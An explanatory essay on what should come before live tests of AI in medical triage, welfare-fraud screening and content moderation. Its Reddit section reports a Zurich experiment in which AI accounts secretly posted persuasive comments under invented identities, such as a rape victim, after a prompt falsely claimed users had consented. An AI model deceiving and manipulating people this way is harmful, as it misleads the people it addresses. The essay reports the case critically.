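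This is the second time the tool improved the notes without clearly helping patients, and there are several possible reasons. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician writes. Agweyu and colleagues had also designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for any tool to achieve. And clinicians often didn't follow the advice. The physicians considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them and ignored 23%. The physicians judged the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

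A triage team that plans to measure only how good the ratings look should expect the same gap. Its protocol needs at least one outcome that matters to patients, such as how long people with true emergencies wait for treatment.

### How much harm a trial can rule out

The trial recorded 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. This result is more reassuring the more patients the trial included. If a tool seriously harms a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so if the tool seriously harms none of n patients, a team can be about 95% confident that the true risk is below 3/n.

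Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, and the last column applies each risk to that number.

| Patients seen with the tool, none harmed by it | The risk could still be as high as | Patients harmed per year at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 12,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 2,400 |
| 4,693 | 1 in 1,564 | 256 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 12 |

When the safety board held its first review, about 500 patients had seen a clinician who had the tool. The board could have spotted a common harm by then, but not a rare one. The third row shows the number of patients in the final analysis whose clinician had the tool. These limits are somewhat optimistic because they assume reviewers recognise every harm the tool causes. If a clinician sends a patient home on the tool's bad advice and the patient dies, reviewers may attribute the death to the illness.

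Agweyu and colleagues say their results do not show that the tool is free of rare harms. Detecting modest differences in rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers and the other organisations involved decided not to extend the trial. A clinic that adopts the tool on this evidence should keep monitoring for harm.

### Emergency departments and chatbots

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much bigger benefits from AI triage. Over 23 days in autumn 2024, nurses triaged 18,000 adults in the emergency department of a public hospital in Istanbul. For a third of them, nurses entered the patient's age, sex and main symptoms into Infermedica's software, which suggested how urgent the case was. For the rest, they used one of two standard methods. The odds of dying in the department were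 61% lower with the software than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard methods, and the complication rate was 4.4% rather than 10.3%.

It's hard to believe that a better-ordered queue could do this much. By a rough calculation, the narrow margin of error on the death rate would require about 500 deaths among 12,000 patients, an extraordinary number for a study that excluded anyone who needed immediate life-saving treatment. The nurses had also just been trained in all three methods, and the study didn't compare the software with the three-colour system the hospital normally uses. Boğa describes the study as randomised but concedes that it can't firmly establish cause and effect, so a better trial is still needed.

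*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The tool fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks, a decline that a one-week pilot might have missed.

The SHAKED team followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first small-scale use of AI decision support with patients. Researchers using it should report who used the tool, how those users were trained, whether they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and how the software changed during the study. SPIRIT-AI applies to the written plan for a later trial. The plan should specify the software's version, the skills its users need, how its output will contribute to decisions, and how the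 team will handle missing or poor-quality data and analyse errors.

Both guidelines would help an ethics committee see what is missing from an application. But they cover what researchers should describe, not how safe a tool has to be, so a team could follow them fully and still test a dangerous tool.

Chatbots that advise people at home are harder to test silently, because patients have to see what the chatbot writes. A team could still hide the most important part, the chatbot's rating of how urgent the case is. The chatbot would ask about the symptoms and record its rating, and a nurse would then give the patient the actual advice. This would test the chatbot on people who are really ill, which the Oxford trial could not do, before anyone relied on its ratings. A supervised pilot like AMIE's could follow.

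Live tests have also tended to leave out the sickest patients. The Istanbul study, the Kenyan trial and the AMIE pilot all excluded people whom staff recognised as emergencies. This was the right way to protect them, but it means these studies provide little evidence of how the software would have rated such patients. Emergencies that look routine are also dangerous, and they are rare enough that a pilot of a few hundred patients may include hardly any.

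A silent trial can include both groups, because everyone still gets ordinary care. It can also be very large. The Istanbul hospital receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day, so it could run triage software silently on 100,000 visits in about five weeks. Experts couldn't review that many records, but they could review those of every patient who died or went to intensive care, and a random sample of the rest.

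## What should come before a test of AI in benefits decisions?

A patient who dislikes a clinic's AI tool can sometimes go to another clinic, but a claimant has only one benefits agency. The payment is a legal entitlement, so a faulty score can cost people money they are legally owed. The agency also saves money when it rejects a claim, even wrongly. If it judges a test by savings, it will count it as a success when an honest claimant gives up halfway through the paperwork.

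Mistakes in fraud detection have hurt a lot of people. Dutch officials used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Even so, US rules require less independent review for research on benefits than for research on medicine.

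### The US exemption for benefit programmes

In 1975, Georgia wanted to test whether small charges would stop people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, from seeking care they hardly needed. It proposed charging $2 for most doctor visits and up to $25 for a hospital stay. Federal law banned these charges for the poorest recipients, but section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal health secretary waive such rules for an "experimental, pilot, or demonstration project". The department approved Georgia's project.

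At the time, an IRB had to review federally funded projects with human subjects. Georgia certified that its project had no human subjects. The department thought an IRB should review the surveys of recipients, because the questions might cause shame or embarrassment. It did not think an IRB should review the charges, because it saw them as a purely financial burden. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held that this distinction "defies logic", since the charges would force families to choose between medical care and basic living needs. The judge left the department's approval in place, but ordered the project to stop after 45 days unless an IRB reviewed it and the state acted on any recommendations.

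Seven years later, the department, by then called Health and Human Services (HHS), removed the requirement. Its *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983) freed studies of benefit programmes, application procedures and payment levels from IRB review. HHS argued that state and federal officials already examined these projects closely, and that a second review caused delay and expense. It also thought that programme officials understood eligibility rules better than IRB members did, and pointed out that these officials regularly made similar decisions outside research.

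Most of the roughly 50 comments came from advocacy groups, and most of those groups opposed the exemption. A presidential commission on medical ethics objected that officials reviewing their own programmes could not replace independent reviewers. It proposed keeping IRB review for projects that reduce anyone's benefits. HHS refused because "many, if not most" of the projects could be construed as reducing benefits.

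This is a poor argument for an exemption, because outside review is more important if most of the experiments might take something away from poor people. HHS had a better point about expertise, since a board of doctors and psychologists may know little about housing allowances. But it could have solved that problem by adding caseworkers, welfare lawyers and claimants to the board.

Under the 1983 rule, a project that the health secretary found to endanger participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being could not receive federal money without their written consent. The current exemption has no such condition. A revision that took effect in 2018 extended the exemption to projects that a federal department supports but does not run, according to UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. The department must now put each project on a public list before it starts, according to guidance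 from UAB, a university in Alabama. Older HHS guidance also requires projects to have specific authority in federal law and rules out significant intrusions on privacy.

A federal pilot of a fraud score could qualify, because it studies a change in how people obtain benefits. But if investigators read someone's bank statements or visit their home because of a high score, the intrusion would be hard to call insignificant. State and city projects generally don't qualify, but many of them don't need IRB review anyway, because they use no federal money or aren't research. When an IRB does review one, it can waive consent if the study would be impracticable otherwise, and it doesn't have to find that the risk is minimal.

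A project can affect many people even if it is called an experiment. Nearly 17,000 people in Arkansas lost Medicaid coverage after June 2018 under a work requirement that the federal government had approved as an experiment under section 1115, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Section 1115*.

The best argument against requiring individual consent is that few claimants would volunteer for extra fraud checks, and those who did would probably have unusually tidy paperwork. Inviting people to take part works when the experiment offers them money. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti describe an Ontario pilot that invited randomly selected residents to apply and guaranteed single people at least $16,989 a year. The judge in *Crane* suggested offering incentives, which might help a little. An agency that goes ahead without consent needs much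 stronger protections for claimants.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took more care than most cities. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

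Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later obtained the model and its results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how they analysed it. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Staff could see how each fact affected the score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had been labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

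Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

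Whether a model is biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
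| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. Flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so they fared worse on the last. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

Fixing one measure can make another worse. Suppose the city had cancelled enough wrongful flags to bring the non-Dutch figure down from 17.7% to 13.7%. About 28% of the remaining flags against non-Dutch people would then have been wrong, compared with 40% for the Dutch, so the gap in the last row would have doubled. This happens because the two groups had different rates of problems in the data. The table implies that investigators considered 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Those rates may be biased,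 because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Western applicants with problems and non-Western applicants without problems counted for more, and the reverse cases counted for less. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But its bias against full-time parents, which the city hadn't tested for, grew.

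### The claimants' council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and stop considering age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

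The council was right to ask about the 3% figure, because when fraud is this rare, most flags will be wrong even if the software is fairly accurate. The figure is an imperfect guide, though, since Smart Check also looked for serious errors that weren't fraud.

The project manager doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and he may have been right. Its members were asking whether the city should profile applicants at all, a question no bias test could settle. That was a decision for elected politicians, but the city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

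### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, gives the pilot's dates as April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) According to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

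Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably produced the extra flags because it had learned from cases in which more than half the applicants had a problem, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The city could have seen the problem before the pilot by comparing the share of applications that the model flagged with the caseworkers' 7%.

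The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it may be partly due to chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 100 people, a 22% gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men, a difference that chance alone often produces. The model would have had to wrongly flag about 300 people before chance became an unlikely explanation for the same gap. The published gaps have no margins of error. Before a pilot, a team should work out how many people it needs to detect the bias it is worried about.

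The test also needs a comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two. (According to the Pulitzer Center article, though, a person reviewed the same applications.) Unless caseworkers independently screen some applications over the same months, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the applicants changed.

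In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that the city was returning to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured.

Berkers has a point, since stopping the pilot did nothing for the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers wrongly flagged. But the team could have continued its work on past applications, without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. The city could also have used what it learned to correct its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

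Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has also found bias in a fraud model already in use. The model selects which requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, should be checked. An internal analysis from February 2024, which the *Guardian* reported that December, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision. But an unwarranted check can cause delay and stress even if that person makes the right decision.

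### Robodebt

Tests for accuracy and bias can also miss the most basic fault, that the agency has no legal right to do what the software does. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

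Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and require them to repay benefits they had been fully entitled to.

Under the law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. A software test would have shown that the system divided annual income by 26 correctly. A comparison with payslips would have revealed many wrong debts, but officials could have treated these as an error rate to reduce. A welfare lawyer would have seen that the agency had no right to demand money based on an average, even if the error rate was low.

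The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the social services department had legal advice against income averaging, the method used to calculate debts, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention the problem. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". By the time it ended, the government had demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The department had the right expertise, but its lawyers could only advise. A benefits pilot should not start until a lawyer has confirmed in writing that the decision is lawful, and whoever approves the pilot should read that advice in full.

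### What governments require before a test

In the United States, federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo to their heads from the White House budget office. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. AI used to make benefits decisions or detect benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, and give people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Much of this comes from the Biden-era memo that the 2025 memo replaced, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

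A pilot is exempt from these minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. To qualify, the agency must also let people opt in and out "when possible" and apply the practices "where practicable".

This gives agencies a lot of freedom, because the memo doesn't define "limited" and the officer who certifies a pilot may also be responsible for promoting AI. A pilot of 10,000 claims might be small for a federal agency and still do a lot of harm. The exemption makes sense for a silent trial, but it also covers pilots that affect people's payments, where an appeal matters most.

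The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems "in production". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a small pilot if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. Tests on sample data or in a sandbox are outside the directive.

Before such a pilot, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system from level 1 (little impact) to level 4 (very high impact). Systems rated level 2 or higher also need a peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review and recommends several reviewers, with both technical and ethical expertise. Reviewers should disclose any conflicts of interest and preferably come from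 outside the department.

| | US budget office memo | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI, but not systems that follow only rules written by people | Any system that replaces or assists human judgement |
| Pilots that affect real people | Exempt on four conditions | Covered |
| Independent review | One reviewer inside the agency, who did not help develop the system; optional for many pilots | At least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and two at level 4 |
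| Published beforehand | No assessment, though agencies list pilots in an annual inventory | The impact assessment, and the peer review or a summary |
| Legal advice | General duty to follow the law | Required from the concept stage |

Robodebt shows why the first and last rows matter. Its income averaging was a fixed rule written by people, so the US memo would not have covered it. The Canadian directive probably would have, because the rule replaced an official's judgement about what someone had earned, and it would have brought in lawyers at the start.

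Canada's system has gaps too. Its peer reviewers can't block a launch, and a department may reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The directive also doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit. The US memo covers only federal agencies, although states run much of the American benefits system. It also gives claimants no rights they can enforce in court.

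Amsterdam did most of what Canada requires, including human rights and data protection assessments, and Smart Check still failed. The city could not predict from this preparation how the model would treat new applicants. But it had measured its caseworkers' bias, chosen a definition of fairness and kept the pilot fairly small, so it could recognise the failure and stop after about 1,600 applications.

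### Testing with advisers first

Before a pilot involves any claimants, the agency can test the system with benefits advisers, who help people with claims and appeals and know where the process goes wrong. It could give them 50 invented claims, including people with irregular wages, shared custody, several recent addresses or no bank account. The advisers would see which claims the software flags and the letter each person would receive, then try to correct any mistakes using only the options open to a claimant.

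An adviser who had spent years helping casual workers would probably have spotted the flaw in Robodebt from a single example. Advisers can also say whether a claimant would understand the agency's letter and could realistically find the required documents by the deadline. The agency should pay advisers for this work and let them publish their objections, so that it can't present their help as approval.

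A silent trial on live claims can follow. During the trial, the agency should check a random sample of claims that neither the software nor the caseworkers flagged, because otherwise it won't know what both missed. The Government of Canada describes a similar safeguard in its impact assessment of a machine-learning tool for benefits. Staff make random manual checks of claims where no change in benefits is expected.

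### Protections for claimants in a pilot

A pilot needs at least four protections:

- **No payment stops because of a score.** A caseworker must find a specific problem in the claim and write it down before the agency stops or reduces a payment. Amsterdam had three employees between the score and the decision, but an investigation can itself delay a first payment. The agency should therefore keep paying existing claimants during a check, and offer new applicants in need a provisional payment.
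- **Notice.** Claimants should know that the agency is testing software, what information it uses and how to get help. Anyone it flags should get the specific reason for the check. The agency can do this without revealing the exact formula.
- **A fast appeal.** Someone who did not see the score should decide the appeal before the next rent payment is due. If that takes longer, the payment should continue in the meantime.
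- **Repayment.** The agency should repay what it wrongly withheld and cover the resulting costs, such as late fees, without waiting for the claimant to ask. It should set aside money for this before the pilot begins.

These protections cost money, and some provisional payments will go to people who weren't entitled to them. In a pilot of limited size, the agency can estimate that loss beforehand and cap it, while a claimant who misses a rent payment may have no way to limit the damage.

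A right of appeal is unlikely to persuade claimants to accept AI in benefits decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it. An agency should offer appeals because they correct mistakes, but it shouldn't treat them as evidence that claimants accept the test.

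The agency also needs stopping rules that don't depend on how much money it saves. It could pause the pilot if the software flags more people than caseworkers do, if a smaller share of its flags are correct, or if the gap between groups exceeds a limit set beforehand. Amsterdam monitored similar results, but it left the decision to stop to a politician who had to defend the project in public. An independent group that includes claimants could make that decision sooner. The group should also count eligible people who abandon their claims after a check, because those claims will appear as savings in the agency's accounts.

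## What should come before a test of AI in content moderation?

Content moderation means checking what people post against a platform's rules and deciding whether to remove it. A moderation tool makes far more decisions than a benefits model. Amsterdam tried Smart Check on about 1,600 live applications, while a platform with a billion posts a day receives that many posts in under a second. Most wrongful removals do less harm than a missed rent payment, but there can be very many of them, and a threat that the tool leaves up can be very serious.

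### How platforms test a moderation tool

*Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023) describes the usual steps, based on interviews with platforms and software vendors for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Developers start with past posts that people have already labelled. They generally aim for a score near 95%, although some use models that score in the 70s. The tool sends posts to human reviewers when its classification is uncertain. Developers can therefore inflate the score by having the tool treat more posts as uncertain, which reduces its mistakes, but only as long as reviewers have time to check the extra posts.

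The next step is a silent trial, which engineers call a shadow deployment. They then let the tool act on a small share of live posts, and go back to the old version if something breaks. They may also run an A/B test, where the old and new tools each handle some of the posts, and compare the results.

Engineers use the small live test mainly to check that the new model doesn't disrupt other software. But it is also the first stage at which the tool can delete someone's post, so it is a consequential test even if nobody describes it that way. In an A/B test, the tool's mistakes can also hurt people outside the test. For example, the new tool may miss a threat against someone whose own posts the old tool still handles.

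As with the hidden alerts in Kenya, the team should decide before a silent trial which flags can't wait until it ends. Credible threats to kill someone, for example, should go straight to human moderators.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only once it consistently beats current methods. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's other reported results cover scams and impersonation. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the systems judge hate speech or political insults, where it is harder to say what breaks the rules.

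The largest platforms release about a thousand new models a day, according to Winder and colleagues, and spammers quickly learn to evade old ones. A committee could not read a plan for every release, but it could approve limits in advance, such as how many posts a new model may remove in its first hour. It could separately review any change that extends a tool to a new language or lets it remove posts without a human check.

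### Why a low error rate still means many wrongful removals

Suppose people publish a billion posts in a day and 0.5% of them, or 5 million, break the rules. Suppose also that a tool catches 90% of these, or 4.5 million. The number of wrongful removals depends on what the tool does with the other 995 million posts.

| Share of legitimate posts the tool removes | Wrongful removals per day | Share of all removals that are wrong |
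|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950,000 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 995,000 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 99,500 | 2% |

Overall accuracy does not show this. The tool in the first row classifies 99.0% of posts correctly, but a tool that removed nothing would classify 99.5% correctly.

The rarer a violation is, the larger the share of a detector's removals that are mistakes. If 1 post in 10,000 recruits for a terrorist group, a detector that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly removes 0.1% of all others will remove 90,000 recruitment posts and about a million legitimate ones from a billion posts. About 92% of its removals would be mistakes.

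Meta's published figures show the same pattern. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter. But about one in ten of its removals was wrong. The rate has changed little since. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Meta gives only upper limits for the totals, but if it removed 0.5% of 200 billion items in a quarter and a tenth of those removals were wrong, it would have made 100 million mistakes, or roughly a million a day.

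Even a small live test can therefore affect many people. If the tool in the second row handled 1% of the billion posts for one day, it would wrongly remove about 9,950 posts. The plan should state this number, because "1% of traffic" sounds harmless.

The team also needs to find the tool's mistakes. Many people never appeal a wrongful removal, so reviewers should check a random sample of removals as well as the appeals. Missed violations are harder to count. The invented tool misses 500,000 a day, but these are only about 1 in 2,000 of the posts it leaves up, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those posts would find about five. The plan has to include enough reviewers for this work, or the test will barely measure missed violations, even if it measures wrongful removals fairly well.

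Software faults can also suddenly increase the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A stopping rule that pauses the tool when removals jump would limit the damage from a fault like this.

### Which experts, and which languages?

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a tool wrongly removes 0.1% of posts in most languages but 1% in a language that makes up 2% of posts, the overall rate is about 0.12%, even though speakers of that language lose legitimate posts ten times as often as everyone else.

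*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) suggests that the gaps are large, and not only for small languages. The researchers simulated moderation of tweets using the best publicly available models and the number of moderators that platforms report. On average across six languages, this prevented only 24.5% of people's exposure to hate speech. English, French and German speakers got meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Full automation wouldn't solve the problem, because it would either remove many harmless posts or miss a lot of hate speech. Many of the false alarms were swearing and aggression that didn't target a protected group. Platforms' private models may do better than the public ones tested.

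Before a live test, the team should know the system's error rate in each language in which it plans to remove posts. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but that figure doesn't measure how often the systems make mistakes.

Before the test, people who speak the languages being moderated have to help measure how well the AI handles them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a set of tests in ten languages for which native speakers wrote matching pairs of hateful and harmless examples. It also describes AfriHate, a collection in fifteen African languages, on which models' performance depended heavily on the language. Most safety tests leave out posts that mix languages, although many people write that way every day. *LionGuard 2* (2025), on a moderation tool for Singapore, reports that an earlier version,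 a fairly simple classifier, could outperform large language models on local mixed-language posts. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes another approach, giving a language model texts from minority communities to consult when it judges a post.

Experienced moderators know which harmless posts resemble violations. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites people from marginalised groups whose posts about hate speech were taken down while the hate speech stayed up. A moderator who had handled such complaints would put posts like these in the test set.

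Extremism specialists can distinguish a recruitment video from a news report that quotes it. Since March 2026, for example, Meta has planned to remove content about the QAnon conspiracy theory when it appears with signs of a threat, which requires someone who can recognize a threat in that movement's slang.

The law also makes specialists necessary for child abuse material, because most companies aren't allowed to keep it. Winder and colleagues found that some vendors therefore send their training software to an authorised body, such as a police force, which runs it and returns anonymous results. The developers never see what their tool got wrong, so someone at the authorised body has to examine the errors and have the power to say that the tool isn't ready.

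### When labellers disagree

A moderation test counts a removal as wrong if a human labeller would have left the post up, so the result depends on who the labellers are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative labellers were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If a team hires only one kind of labeller, its test can be biased even when the labels are very consistent.

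Labels also change over time. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A team that switched on a new tool in the same months might have blamed the tool for the increase. The team should keep the labelling instructions the same throughout a test, and have the same people label posts handled by the old and new tools, without knowing which tool made each decision.

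### The people who label the test material

Labelling can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture to help train a safety filter for OpenAI, for less than $2 an hour. One said he had recurring visions afterwards.

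AI could spare people much of the repetitive review of graphic content, which Meta (2026) lists among the jobs it wants AI to take over. But people have to label new content to build and test that AI, and some of this labeling is particularly unpleasant. Winder and colleagues report that companies working with video have it labeled frame by frame. Companies also send people the posts that are hardest for models to classify, so automation can leave reviewers with fewer but more difficult cases.

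Good testing conflicts with the welfare of labellers because at least two people have to look at each item to measure disagreement, which doubles the exposure. For the worst material, a team could reuse old labels that are still valid and ask for a second opinion on only a sample. It could also show the material in grey and without sound, limit labellers' hours, and let them skip items without losing pay. Counselling should continue after the contract ends, because symptoms may not appear straight away.

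An ethics committee should ask about all this even if the test uses only old posts. In the United States, the exemption for brief, harmless tasks would hardly cover someone who spends a week watching violent videos.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Platforms constantly run live tests on their users, and ethics committees rarely review them because US research rules usually don't cover a company testing its own product with its own money. The two best-known disputes about experiments on users, at Facebook and on Reddit, are relevant here even though neither involved a moderation tool, because a live moderation test also changes what people see without asking them.

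To test whether emotions spread online, Facebook left some posts with positive or negative words out of the news feeds of about 690,000 people for one week in January 2012, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains. The study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014, because users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and no outside body had properly reviewed the plan.

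Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB decided the project was outside its responsibility because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes, so the experiment escaped review without anyone having to break a rule. The journal then published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). In the passage Retraction Watch quotes, the editors accept that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worry that people had no chance to give informed consent or opt out.

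### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In the Zurich case, a committee did see the plan beforehand. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) count 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. Its invented characters included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

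*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to see only the post, to also receive a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, or to imitate comments that had previously succeeded. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The AI earned one for 17% of comments based on the post alone, 18% of personalised comments and 9% of imitations, compared with 3% for human comments. More than half of the 1,061 posts disappeared before the analysis, which could have skewed these figures.

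A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers told users nothing until the study was over, and broke the community's ban on undisclosed AI comments. Their instructions to the AI that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. In their write-up, they said the committee had approved the study. The university said its committee's recommendations weren't legally binding.

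The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they also asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do this, that the risks were "minimal" and that the findings were important. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers had argued that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible. They later apologised and decided not to publish.

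The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. If so, the approval should not have applied until another institution agreed to oversee the work.

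The committee spotted the main problems seven months before the experiment's first comment. Its advice was good but made no difference because the researchers could ignore it. If the committee had been able to insist on the platform's rules, the experiment could not have gone ahead in that form.

### Experiments designed with communities

J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who studies online communities, has shown that large experiments on Reddit can be run without hiding them from a community's moderators. For a study published in 2019, Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13 million subscribers. Software posted the community's rules at the top of some discussions, chosen at random from 2,190. Displaying the rules made newcomers' comments more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow them and increased the number of newcomers taking part by 70% on average.

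The moderators had a practical question, knew what the software would do and could have switched it off. The test was also much gentler than the Zurich experiment, since displaying the rules deceives nobody. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend open research like this. The r/changemyview moderators take a similar view and say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

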